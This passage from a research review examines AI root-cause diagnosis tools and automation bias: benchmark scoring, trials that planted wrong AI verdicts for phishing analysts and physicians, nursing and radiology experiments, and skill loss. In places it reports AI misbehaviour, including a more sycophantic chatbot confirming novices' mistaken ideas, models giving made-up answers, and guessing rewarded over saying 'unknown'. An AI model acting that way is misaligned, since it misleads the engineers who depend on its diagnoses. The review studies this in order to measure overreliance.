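Groundedness is worth scoring for two reasons, even though someone handling an incident may not care why a diagnosis is right. First, an engineer who checks a correct diagnosis by following bad evidence may reject it, which is underreliance caused by the report. Second, a model that is right by luck may be wrong about the next incident. For example, a model that blames the shop's address service because most past reports mention it will be right only until a different service fails. Correctness still has to be scored separately, because a report can be well cited and wrong, like the one that blames the 14:09 release.

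A third property is how readily a model answers "unknown". This matters most when the telemetry doesn't contain the cause, as when ARGUS investigated the deleted software image. An honest answer would then list what the system examined and leave the cause open. Every incident in OpenRCA and ITBench-AA has a known cause, and both benchmarks give "unknown" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can't lower its score by guessing.

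On a benchmark, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score, but the same guess can waste an engineer's time. For example, an engineer might need 40 minutes to diagnose an incident by hand and 5 to check an AI diagnosis, catch 80% of wrong diagnoses, and lose an extra hour to each one they miss. A diagnosis with a 10% chance of being right would then raise the expected time to about 52 minutes, while an immediate "unknown" would leave it at 40. With these figures, a guess saves time on average only if it has at least a 33% chance of being right.

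A related error is to find a fault in a healthy system. *Causely* (2026), the vendor Causely's study of a product it sells, describes an agent that reported an incident when no fault was active. The agent diagnosed 75% of root causes correctly from raw telemetry, and 100% when it could consult the product, which works out causes in advance and can return "no active root cause". The false alarm is the more useful finding, because it could not have appeared in a benchmark made up entirely of failures.

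The wording of a request also affects whether a model claims a cause that the evidence doesn't support. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models declined to claim a cause in 92% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice about the same data. A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases for every model, so the models could recognise the gap in the evidence. Engineers in an outage almost always want practical advice, but Okumura used management scenarios, so the percentages may differ for telemetry.

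Outside incident response, Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which tests both factual recall and hallucination (making up answers). The two need separate scores because models with the same number of wrong answers can differ in both. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines to answer 4, while another answers 50 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 44. The first gave a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 12% for the second.

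AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts from training, whereas a diagnosis depends on data the model has just fetched. A team choosing a tool would need to run an equivalent test on incidents, with some of the telemetry removed so that "unknown" is the right answer.

### Models and experts on the same questions

Few benchmarks test people as well as models. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on questions about graphs from 63 real incidents at Datadog, a vendor of monitoring software. The company's engineers post these graphs in a chat channel while they work on an incident. A language model that could read the whole discussion drafted multiple-choice questions about the graphs, and the researchers, mainly from Datadog and Carnegie Mellon University, filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 750. The easiest questions ask whether a graph contains an anomaly.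 Others ask when it began or how large it was, and the hardest ask whether anomalies in two graphs are related and which came first. Reading graphs is one step in a diagnosis, so the scores do not show the share of incidents that the models or experts could solve.

GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, and the newer GPT-5.4 answered 61.3%. Datadog reported that its own experimental model scored 63.9% on the test, which Datadog also created, barely above GPT-5. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 45.1%. Two monitoring experts averaged 72.7%, and two researchers without that expertise averaged 69.7%. All four studied time series at Datadog, and they took the test as a tedious questionnaire with graphs they could not manipulate, unlike an on-call shift.

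On the 188 questions the experts answered, they beat GPT-5 by less than four percentage points. By Xie and colleagues' counts, GPT-5 missed 58 of those questions, so it got about 69% right. The overall scores differ by ten points, but GPT-5's 62.7% covers the full set of questions, and the experts answered only a quarter of it. Only two experts took part, so the gap on the shared questions is too small to rank models against experts.

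The experts and GPT-5 often missed different questions. Both experts were wrong on 23, and GPT-5 answered 11 of those correctly. At least one expert correctly answered 46 of the 58 that GPT-5 missed. Xie and colleagues note that the experts tended to misjudge fine visual detail or misread instructions, while the models' errors came from gaps in domain knowledge and sometimes from made-up, inconsistent answers.

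From this, the researchers calculate that an expert and a model could together reach 87.2%. They took one expert's answers and one model's, and counted a question as solved if either answer was right. Nobody worked with a model to get that number, and the method in effect assumes a judge who always recognises the right answer when it is one of the two.

A person who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would do much worse. Picking at random between two answers gives the average of their accuracies, here about 71%, slightly less than the expert would score alone. Where a person scores between 71% and 87% depends on how well they can tell the difference, which the test did not measure.

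The same gap affects the benchmarks with staged faults. Two tools could each misdiagnose 40 incidents in 100 and get the same score for correctness. The first might make mistakes like the one about the background save at 12:20, which engineers can spot by glancing at the timestamps. The second might wrongly blame a release that went out just before the errors, and support the claim with accurate links. Engineers would probably catch far more of the first tool's mistakes. To find out how many, researchers have to show engineers the diagnoses and record what they do.

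## Experiments with engineers and security analysts

No published trial appears to have compared on-call engineers working unaided with engineers given a mix of correct and deliberately wrong AI diagnoses of telemetry. The closest evidence comes from security operations centre (SOC) analysts, who triage alerts about possible attacks; IT administrators, who troubleshoot from logs; and programmers, who look for faults in code. Most of these experiments measure how much an AI tool helps on average. One large trial also included deliberately wrong answers, and it is the best guide so far to what on-call engineers might do.

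### Wrong verdicts on phishing emails

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent from his employer, Microsoft, that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious. Fifty-two worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on every email and could open a short explanation. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order, with likely threats first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

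The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For each one, he reversed the agent's verdict and attached its explanation for a similar email of the opposite kind. A forged Microsoft 365 message, for instance, came with the agent's explanation of why a genuine one was harmless. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The instructions for the analysts with AI listed its accuracy as 80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for the others.

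The table shows how often analysts who saw a verdict gave the same answer, and how often the unaided group reached that answer independently.

| Agent's verdict | Same answer, with AI | Same answer, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", right | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts with AI missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while unaided analysts missed 17%. The agent's false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, since about half the unaided analysts also wrongly judged those emails malicious. Without the unaided group for comparison, the 54% in the second row would look like serious overreliance.

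Liu and Gao found a similar asymmetry in language models, which overlooked more security flaws when given a false note that a safety check was present. If on-call engineers are like these analysts, a false statement that the address service is healthy is more dangerous for the shop's engineer than a false statement that the payment service is at fault.

Despite the missed emails, the AI improved the analysts' work overall. Based on the table, analysts with the AI judged about 21 of the 25 emails correctly, compared with 17 for the unaided group. The students in Skitka's flight experiment also did better overall with an aid, but worse when it failed.

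It is also unclear whether the analysts trusted the agent too much. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on points and speed. An analyst who copied every one of the agent's verdicts would have scored 35 out of 40. By the averages in the table, the analysts with AI scored about 33 and the unaided group about 29, so analysts with AI could have earned more in less time by copying more. But a successful phishing attack can cost a real company far more than four times as much as a false alarm, and relying on the agent to the same degree would then be reckless.

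Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. His main result, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time, assumes this arrangement and an agent that makes no mistakes. About 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, because analysts who saw the planted misses still caught 54% of them. By these figures, if the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, analysts would catch about 81% by reviewing everything and about 70% by reviewing only the flagged emails.

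An on-call diagnosis is harder to judge than an email because it involves many possible causes rather than two possible answers, and the evidence is spread across several teams' systems rather than held in one folder. But an engineer can try a remedy and see whether the errors stop.

### Average gains from Copilot for Security

Two earlier trials used tasks closer to log analysis, but neither included planted errors. Microsoft staff ran both to measure the benefits of Copilot for Security, an AI assistant the company sells.

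Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, had 147 security professionals and 149 novices investigate a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud. Half of them had Copilot. Among the professionals, Copilot users scored 9.74 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 9.07 for the others. Most of the difference came from questions about what the attackers' scripts did. On questions about how to respond, the two groups scored almost the same, and Copilot users took 26% longer. The researchers suspect this was because the tool took 20 seconds or more to open, which matters in a short task. Novices gained much more, scoring 9.67 with Copilot and 7.15 without.

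The professionals also wrote a summary of the incident. Copilot users, who could paste in the tool's own summary, included 49% more of the key facts on a list drawn up by experts than those without Copilot. A language model scored the summaries, and Edelman and colleagues note that they did not ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would therefore get the same content score as one with only the seven. Microsoft nonetheless cites the 49% in its marketing as evidence of "more accurate" reports. *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a Microsoft infographic about the same trial, calls the results "astounding".

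Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, recruited 182 people through a freelancer marketplace and analysed results from 181. One task was to work out from a day's logs which access rules had stopped users signing in. Another was to find the settings that put a device in breach of company policy. Both tasks involve small diagnoses, but participants did not have to choose a remedy or deal with an ongoing failure. Copilot users scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, against 5.18 for the control group, and took an estimated 30% less time. The gains were smaller on the device faults, where accuracy was 25% higher and time 16% lower. The control group was allowed to use other AI tools, and a quarter did, so the trial may understate the gain over working without AI.

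The time savings in both trials are not simple differences between two groups' times. Because Copilot users also scored higher, the researchers estimated how long the control group would have needed to match them. They fitted a line to the control group's results,

*T* = *α* + *β* · *A*,

where *T* is a person's time and *A* their score. Putting the Copilot group's average score into the formula gave the administrators in the control group about 63 minutes, compared with the 44 that Copilot users took. The method treats differences between people as if they showed what extra time would do for one person. That is doubtful, since people who work longer may also be more careful or more skilled. On the administrators' multiple-choice questions the line even sloped the wrong way, with slower people in the control group scoring lower.

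Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a similar trial by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, using a product from the vendor Dropzone AI. The 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins. According to Shapefin, those who used AI were 22–29% more accurate and finished 45–61% faster. Dropzone supported the project, although IT Brief UK reports that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

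These averages do not show what people did when the AI was wrong. A tool that is usually right can raise the average score even if its users accept all its mistakes. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that Microsoft's evaluations do not establish how the tools change analysts' decisions.

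### Correcting AI-written incident summaries

Researchers can also study the mistakes a model makes on its own, without planting errors. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) did this in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, with 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents, including malware infections and leaked credentials. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read each incident's ticket, with the investigators' notes, and wrote the short summary that closes a case. Writing this summary is easier than making a diagnosis because the investigators had already found the facts.

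The analysts made 211 comparisons between an AI summary and the one a colleague had written at the time, and preferred the colleague's in 61%. They pointed out factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of the comparisons and missing details in 35%, but factual errors in the human summary in only 4%. Some of the AI's errors would matter when judging an incident's severity. One summary gave the impression that a defence had blocked the malware before it could run, although its first stage had run. Another falsely stated that a project's owner was working to improve security.

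The analysts then wrote new summaries, some from scratch and some by editing an AI draft. They typically changed about 27% of the draft's text. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Two analysts who had not taken part preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons.

The comparison favours the edited drafts, so that result is weaker evidence for having people correct an AI's work than it sounds. Analysts had written the originals during their normal work in 2022 or 2023, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the editors were taking part in a study of summaries. The summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the experiment would have made a fairer comparison. More importantly for the question of automation bias, the study measured how much people corrected, but not how many of the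 AI's errors remained afterwards.

One analyst valued writing the summary because it was a chance to check that the investigation had followed every lead and that the story made sense. An analyst who starts from a finished draft could easily skip that check. An on-call engineer who reads a diagnosis before looking at any telemetry may miss a similar chance while the incident is still going on.

### Debugging with wrong advice

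In debugging experiments, people can often test the AI's advice within seconds. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, gave 25 programmers nine faulty programs and two hours to repair them. A tool called AutoProof checked each attempted repair by trying to prove mathematically that the program met its specification. Ten programmers could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 had no AI. The researchers planted no wrong advice, but some of the model's advice was wrong.

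Programmers without AI solved more of the problems, and nobody with AI solved the hardest one. Novices seemed to do better with the model, while experienced programmers did better without it. The AI group had only ten people, so these comparisons are weak, and Huang and colleagues avoid detailed statistics for that reason. A stronger model would also have made fewer mistakes.

The screen recordings are more useful than the scores because they show what the researchers call "hallucination loops", in which the model proposed a plausible repair, AutoProof rejected it, and the programmer kept trying variations on the same mistaken idea. In some sessions the model's answer did contain the right repair, but the programmer gave up before reaching it because there were so many irrelevant suggestions.

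Nobody in such a loop accepts a wrong answer in the end, so a count of final answers would show no overreliance. But the programmer loses time by accepting the model's suggestion of where to look. The shop's engineer could make the same mistake. After rolling back the 14:09 release without fixing the failure, the engineer might ask the AI what else could be wrong with the release, even though the result of the rollback was a reason to look elsewhere.

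Experienced programmers were less exposed to this because they used the model less, sending it about five messages each on average, compared with 25 for the less experienced. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) found a related pattern among novices who debugged machine-learning code with ChatGPT. Those who asked it for general guidance mostly did worse than those who used it to carry out their own plan. They more often followed wrong advice, while those with a plan more often ignored right advice. Since the novices chose how to use ChatGPT, the weaker programmers may have been the ones who needed general guidance.

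*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the researchers changed the AI's behaviour. They had 24 novices debug machine-learning code with two chatbots, one of which was more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with the user. The novices suggested about as many mistaken ideas to each chatbot, but the more sycophantic one tended to confirm them, and overreliance rose. An engineer who asks an AI whether the latest release caused an outage could get the same kind of agreement and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

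These errors seem to be more common on harder problems. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI helped people spot phishing and rank passwords, but sometimes misled them when they had to match defences to complex attacks.

People can also trust AI too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged security recommendations from the Dutch government's cyber security centre. They tended to disagree with a recommendation when it came from an AI. Students with more security expertise were more likely to agree with the recommendations. A trial that planted only wrong diagnoses would not detect this underreliance.

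### Liking the help and doing better with it

A clearer explanation does not always produce a better repair. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) had 103 people each fix one short Python program. Some saw Python's standard error message, and others saw a version that a small language model had rewritten, either as a brief practical hint or as a longer explanation. Participants found the rewritten messages less demanding and preferred their tone, and they rated the brief ones best overall.

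With the standard message, 21 of 35 people fixed the program, compared with 25 of 35 who saw the brief hint and 24 of 33 who saw the longer explanation. The differences were not statistically significant, but the rewrites may still have helped, because a real improvement of 11 or 13 percentage points would often not reach significance in groups this small.

For one of the four programs, Python's own error message pointed to the wrong line, while the AI rewrites identified the real fault. Three of the nine people who saw the original message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite. The groups were very small, but the difference suggests that a misleading diagnosis can make a fault harder to fix. In this case, the misleading diagnosis came from Python, and the AI's text corrected it.

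People also overestimate how much time AI saves them. The novices in the trial by Edelman and colleagues thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Part of this gap arose because many people in the control group gave up early. In the trial with administrators, Bono and Xu estimated that Copilot saved 18 minutes, while 42% of its users believed it had saved them more than 30. Nearly all Copilot users in both trials were satisfied with it. Among the security professionals, 97% wanted it for the next such task, although it had raised their accuracy by only 7%.

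The Google analysts were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought that editing an AI draft led to better summaries and five thought that starting from scratch did. Several complained about the effort of checking the AI's facts. The respondents had seen the drafts' errors, whereas the two analysts who later preferred the edited versions saw only the finished text. Surveying engineers about an AI tool could therefore make it look better or worse than it is. A team would learn more by comparing incident times and checking afterwards which diagnoses were wrong.

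### The trial that would fill the gap

In most of these experiments, people investigated systems or incidents they did not know. The security professionals in the Copilot trial also had to work without their usual tools. AI may help people in these conditions more than it helps an engineer who has run a service for years. A trial with on-call engineers should therefore use a test copy of their own company's system, or train them on a new one first.

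The researchers would break that system in known ways, as SREGym does, and have each engineer handle four incidents of up to 30 minutes. One randomly chosen group would work unaided. The others would receive a diagnosis with every alert, three right and one wrong, in random order. Each incident would need a right diagnosis for some engineers and a wrong one for others. Otherwise the researchers could mistake the difficulty of an incident for the effect of a wrong diagnosis.

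The wrong diagnoses should be real mistakes that models made on the same incidents, similar in length and tone to the right ones. Some should blame a harmless release and others should clear the component at fault, because the phishing analysts handled these two kinds of error very differently. The researchers could add time pressure in half of the incidents by showing a rising count of failed orders and having a colleague keep asking for updates. Junior and senior engineers should both take part, with random assignment within each group.

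The main measurements would be the first remedy each engineer tries and the time to mitigation. Overreliance would be the rate at which engineers shown a wrong diagnosis act on it, minus the rate at which unaided engineers reach the same conclusion. A log of the telemetry each engineer opens would show whether they checked the diagnosis and where they looked.

Such a trial would also produce a figure that a team could apply to its own tool. Suppose a right diagnosis saves *s* minutes compared with working unaided, and a wrong one costs *l* extra minutes. If a share *c* of diagnoses is right, the tool shortens incidents on average when

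*c* > *l* / (*s* + *l*).

If a right diagnosis saved 15 minutes and a wrong one added 25, the tool would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time to save time on average. Separate figures for junior and senior engineers could show that the tool helps one group and slows the other.

If wrong diagnoses misled engineers as strongly as the false "not malicious" verdicts misled the phishing analysts, an experiment with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 130 people. Testing whether seniority changes the effect would take about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, even if the difference between juniors and seniors were as large as that effect. Each of Microsoft's trials produced usable results from between 147 and 181 people, so a single large company could run the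 basic comparison. Testing the effect of seniority would probably require several companies to pool their engineers.

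## Experiments on automation bias and skill loss in other work

Researchers have given nurses, doctors and pilots a mix of right and wrong automated advice and recorded how the wrong advice affected their decisions. On-call work lacks trials of this kind. Because none of the participants were repairing software, their mistakes are only indirect evidence about on-call engineers, but the experiments go back more than thirty years. Related studies examine whether people who rely on automation gradually lose the skill they need when it fails.

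### Nurses and a misleading prediction

In June 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and lab results and rated how concerned they were about the patient from 0 to 10. Good judgment meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the rest. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI, an AI prediction of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI annotations that picked out relevant data, or both.

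*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of 3 points. A 100% fall reduces the gap to zero, so the ratings no longer separate the two groups. A 120% fall makes the gap −0.6, which means the nurses are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not emergencies.

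Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Participants followed wrong predictions even when the annotated data on the same screen did not support them. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A written diagnosis gives the reader more to disagree with than a bar does, but a confidence label such as the "Very High" in ARGUS is also a single prominent verdict, and an engineer may see it before reading the evidence.

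Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the AI changed how participants assessed patients, and that participants were not being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to it. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses judged easily on their own, and participants who saw its misleading predictions got those cases wrong too. This explanation may be right, but a nurse who simply copied the prediction would produce the same ratings.

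Because the losses were larger than the gains, an AI like this one has to be right well over half the time to help on average. Using the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, it would break even if it were right about 64% of the time (108 / (60 + 108)). This estimate is rough because the figures describe the AI at its best and worst, and many predictions fall in between. The researchers also distrust averages because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. They want companies to test people working with a strong, a mediocre and a poor AI, and to look at each result separately.

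### Doctors with wrong suggestions

The Ohio State experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show much about whether experience protects people. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on reading mammograms provides better evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

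| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly, though they still got more than half wrong. If engineers are similar, a senior engineer's value would barely show in incidents where the AI is right, and a company could easily conclude from those incidents that juniors with AI do just as well. The table doesn't compare the radiologists with their own unaided readings, so the suggestions may not have caused all the errors in its last column.

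The trial closest in form to an AI diagnosis is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

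Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because the second group got good advice on half its cases. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the advice harmed only those participants, their gap on the altered cases was about 40 points.

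Both groups had AI advice, however, so part of the gap could come from the second group missing out on help rather than being harmed. A 2024 trial with 50 other physicians suggests that this help may be small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have gained so little from the model because they distrusted good answers or asked poor questions.

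*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. It reports that right AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to odds, since a chance of more than 10% can't grow tenfold. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, just as false "not malicious" verdicts left Bono's phishing analysts worse off than no advice.

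### Flight simulators and steady automation

The same pattern appeared in the flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in a journal in 1999. Students often followed the aid's wrong instructions and missed events that it failed to announce. Skitka's report to NASA gives more detail. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid tracked the moving target no better than the others and rated the task as equally difficult, so any attention they saved by not watching the gauges did not noticeably improve the rest of their work.

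Professional pilots did little better in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. On-call engineers who sincerely say that they always verify an AI diagnosis could also be wrong about what they do at 3 a.m.

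An engineer can follow a wrong diagnosis because they never opened the telemetry that contradicts it, because they opened it and explained it away, or because they looked at it without taking it in. A log of the pages each engineer opened would reveal only the first of these failures.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) helps to explain when people stop checking for problems that automation misses. In the experiment, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. Over four half-hour sessions, they had to notice any malfunction the system missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

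After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed than those whose system's reliability changed. Trust in a better machine does not fully explain this, because the constant group included people whose system was always poor. Changing reliability seems to have kept the other group alert. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people did it very well regardless of the system's reliability.

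The last result is the most encouraging for on-call work, because it suggests that an engineer who can concentrate on one diagnosis may check it well. The effect of constancy is harder to apply, because Parasuraman and colleagues' participants watched a screen without a break, whereas an on-call engineer may see two diagnoses a week and have plenty of time to forget the last mistake.

### Whether people and AI do better together

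The result of a single experiment can be due to chance, so it helps to look at many together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to a summary by MIT Sloan.

Write *H* for the performance of people alone, *A* for the AI alone and *C* for the combination. The AI augments people if *C* > *H*. The combination has synergy if it also beats the better of the two, so that

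*C* > max(*H*, *A*).

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts scored higher with the AI than without it, but they would have scored higher still by copying all of its verdicts.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI. Most of the AI systems in their experiments were not generative, so the result might not hold for newer tools. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, tested this on a more recent and almost entirely different set of experiments. It again found that combinations did better than people alone but did not beat the better of the two.

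The two analyses seem to disagree on when AI helps most because they make different comparisons. According to MIT Sloan, combinations are most promising when people outperform the AI, and for creating content. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people alone when the AI outperformed them. For example, if people score 60 and the AI 80, a combined score of 75 is a large gain over people alone but worse than the AI alone. If people score 80 and the AI 60, a combined score of 83 is a small gain over people alone, but it beats both.

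The right comparison for an incident depends on what the company would otherwise do. If an engineer has to approve every remedy anyway, the alternative to AI help is an engineer working alone, so augmentation is the relevant test. Synergy becomes relevant once the company considers letting an agent repair some kinds of fault by itself. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work. In triage, the AI could collect changes, traces and logs from several teams and the engineer could decide what they show together, though the pooled experiments did not test that arrangement on incidents.

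### What happens to unused skill

All of these experiments measured how people decide with the skills they already have. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the skills needed to take over fade without practice, and an operator who has only been watching may not understand the plant's current state well enough to step in. The skilled operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and she doubted that their successors would get that practice.

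A calculation with invented figures shows how this could affect an on-call team without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI diagnoses 95% of incidents correctly and an engineer handles two incidents a week. The engineer used to diagnose about 100 incidents a year by hand, and now diagnoses only the five or so that the AI gets wrong. Assume, as before, that a manual diagnosis takes 40 minutes, a check takes five, and a missed error wastes an hour. If the engineer catches 80% of the AI's errors, diagnosis takes an average of 7.6 minutes across all incidents and 57 minutes for those the AI gets wrong.

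Now suppose that lack of practice doubles the time for a manual diagnosis to 80 minutes and cuts the share of errors caught to 50%. The average time rises to only 10.5 minutes, still far below the 40 minutes before the AI was introduced. But incidents that the AI misdiagnoses now take 115 minutes, about twice as long as when the engineer was in practice.

The best-known evidence on whether using AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during the examination. They compared only examinations done without the AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% after.

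The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Even if the AI caused it, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to a prompt and looked less carefully when it was switched off. Patients would be affected either way, but attention is probably easier to restore than a lost skill. An on-call engineer would be in a similar position if an outage also took down their AI tool.

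### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on people who had not yet learned the skill being tested. The study was a project of the fellows programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fifty-two programmers, most with at least four years' experience, had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

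The group with AI scored 50% on the quiz and the group without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them without AI. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Among people with more than seven years' experience, those with AI also scored lower on average than those without it.

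Screen recordings suggest why debugging suffered. The typical participant without AI had to resolve three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Resolving some of these errors taught concepts that the quiz tested. For instance, Python warns the programmer if the code creates a background task but never waits for it, and fixing that requires understanding how Trio schedules tasks. On-call engineers may also learn from dead ends. In the online shop, an engineer who follows a trace from checkout to the address service learns that payments depend on another team's system. An engineer whose AI names the bad connection limit straight away could fix the fault without learning this.

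How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use. The group without AI took about 23 minutes.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
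| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who relied on the assistant for debugging, the use most like an AI diagnosis, were the slowest and the least able to answer questions afterwards. But only a few people used the assistant in each way, and they chose how to use it, so people may have kept asking for fixes because they were struggling.

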